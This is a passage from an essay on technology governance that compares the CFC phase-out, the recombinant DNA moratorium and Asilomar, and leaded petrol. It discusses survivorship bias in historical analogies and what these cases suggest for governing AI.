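Some observers think the availability of substitutes explains the treaty better than fear does. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. According to Dialogue Earth, the company identified the leading replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, and the chance to sell substitutes made it easier for DuPont to support regulation.

The patented substitutes still had to be developed into products. DuPont cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when new rules seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could bring some to market in about five years if regulation created the demand. So although the substitutes made regulation easier, the prospect of regulation also made them worth developing.

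Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that the ozone hole, the threat of American rules and DuPont's own interests all shaped the Montreal Protocol. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and an international agreement would open a market for more profitable chemicals. It would also bind DuPont's foreign competitors, which an American law could not do.

In early March 1988, months after the treaty, DuPont's chairman told senators that the evidence did "not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions" (quoted in a Greenpeace paper, *Du Pont*). Later that month, a panel of scientists reported that ozone was also falling over the populated northern hemisphere. DuPont then announced that it would phase out CFCs, as INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026) recounts. The new evidence, rather than profit alone, most likely explains the timing. According to Smith (1998),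 other companies in the industry's lobbying alliance felt betrayed.

Public fear therefore explains the 1978 ban better than it explains the treaty. Spray cans were a minor convenience that consumers had already begun to give up, but refrigeration was more than that. By 1987 public concern mattered mainly because it made strict American rules look likely. European governments, whose voters had generally been less worried about aerosols, resisted deep cuts for longer. Falkner (2005) finds that the chemical companies' eventual support helped the treaty succeed.

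### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, such as putting genes from tumour-causing viruses into bacteria. Researchers did much of this work in *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. Michigan Public (2025) reports that some feared creating new pathogens. Scientists generally respected the moratorium, even though nobody had fallen ill.

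About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace a voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Riskier work would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and scientists would not do the most dangerous experiments. Lawyers at the meeting reminded them that they could be liable if someone got hurt.

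The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines applied to researchers with federal money but not to private companies.

That summer Harvard's plan for a new laboratory caused a dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned of "monsters". The city council held public hearings, asked for a temporary halt to the riskier work, and appointed a board of local residents, none of whom did this kind of research. After months of hearing from both sides, the board recommended in January 1977 that the work go ahead with a few more precautions than the NIH required. The council made the recommendations local law. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, so the law does not seem to have driven research away.

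In 1977, Senator Edward Kennedy and other members of Congress introduced bills to extend binding rules to private companies. None passed. Scientists lobbied hard against them, and Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill after new evidence suggested that the risks were smaller than many had thought.

Some of this evidence came from direct tests. Experts concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. In a high-security laboratory, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. From 1979 the NIH relaxed its guidelines step by step, and in 1982 the FDA approved insulin made by modified bacteria.

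### Two readings of Asilomar

Admirers see Asilomar as responsible self-regulation. Scientists halted promising research before anyone had been hurt, told the public why, and started with strict precautions that they could relax as they learned more. They did not deny the danger to protect their funding, as critics later accused nanotechnology researchers of doing.

Critics reply that the scientists narrowed the debate. The organisers set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, leaving a technical question about containment that biologists were best placed to answer. Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. Opponents of legislation could also point to the guidelines when they argued that a law was unnecessary.

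The Cambridge board's review supports part of each view. Its members reached much the same conclusion about safety as the scientists, which suggests that the scientists had not distorted the evidence to suit themselves. But the members also showed that people outside the field could understand the issue and make a sensible decision, so there was little reason to exclude the public.

### A biased sample

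| | Leaded petrol | CFCs | Recombinant DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early image | A more powerful fuel | Safe, useful household chemicals | Promising research that might create new diseases |
| Early evidence of danger | Dead workers, but little data on exposure in the street | A partly confirmed theory | Plausible scenarios and no known victims |
| Who held the evidence | Mainly researchers paid by the industry | University and government scientists | The scientists doing the experiments |
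| Delay | About 50 years from the first warnings to a federal limit | 4 years to the aerosol ban and 13 to the treaty | About 2 years from the letter to the guidelines |
| What changed the image or policy | The Clean Air Act, independent research and catalytic converters | The ozone hole, the threat of American rules and the prospect of substitutes | Safety tests and years without a known outbreak |

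The table suggests that rules come faster when independent scientists hold the evidence. But three cases are too few to establish this, and people remember these three because they make good stories.

Suppose scientists issued early warnings about 200 technologies and were right about 20. Historians write about ten of the 20 but only five of the 180 false alarms, because a disaster that followed an ignored warning is more interesting than one that never happened. Anyone who read all 15 histories would think early warnings were right two-thirds of the time, when the true figure is 10%.

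The sample can be biased in the other direction too. *AI risk and survivorship bias* criticises the argument that people usually overestimate the dangers of new technologies and so are probably overestimating AI's. It points out that people who make this argument choose technologies that turned out to be safe and leave out others, such as airships, which people stopped using for mass transport because they were dangerous. People can be tempted to cite recombinant DNA if they think fears of AI are exaggerated, or leaded petrol if they don't.

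A fairer method would be to list every technology that drew serious warnings in a given period, and only then check how each turned out. *The historical parallels* similarly calls for a wide collection of cases. Such a list would still undercount real dangers. If precautions prevented an epidemic, the warning would look like a false alarm, and the list could not include a technology that had caused human extinction, because nobody would have survived to record it.

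### What scholars have compared with AI

The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* lists 55 analogies for AI and warns against adopting them without reflection. RAND, a research organisation, has compared the governance of AI with that of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear domain. She thinks an analogy can be useful even when two technologies differ greatly, because it can suggest policies that nobody had considered or warn against ones that failed. This supports using historical cases as a source of ideas, but not as a basis for predictions.

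People often compare concerns about AI with the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA. A 2015 study by Grace, summarised in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), found that the scientists of 1975 and people worried about AI both faced new risks that were complicated to reason about. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute held an invitation-only workshop at Asilomar to draft principles for AI. Critics said the workshop, like the 1975 meeting, wrongly excluded the public.

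Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974, genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology* (2023) compares Berg's letter with the 2023 letter that asked AI companies to pause. The letters had very different results. Berg and his colleagues asked a small field to put off a few specific experiments, some of which they had planned to do themselves, and nobody was yet selling a product. The 2023 signers asked competing companies to stop improving their products. AI researchers also cannot yet weaken a model as reliably as biologists could weaken a strain of bacteria.

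*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats the Montreal Protocol as a possible model for AI. According to the paper, the treaty worked because scientists agreed about the risk, companies could identify alternatives, and poorer countries received money and technology. AI develops faster, involves more kinds of organisation and offers more immediate competitive advantages. Finding substitutes may be the hardest part to copy. Refrigerator buyers did not care which gas kept their food cold, but AI companies' customers are paying for the same abilities that could make the systems dangerous.
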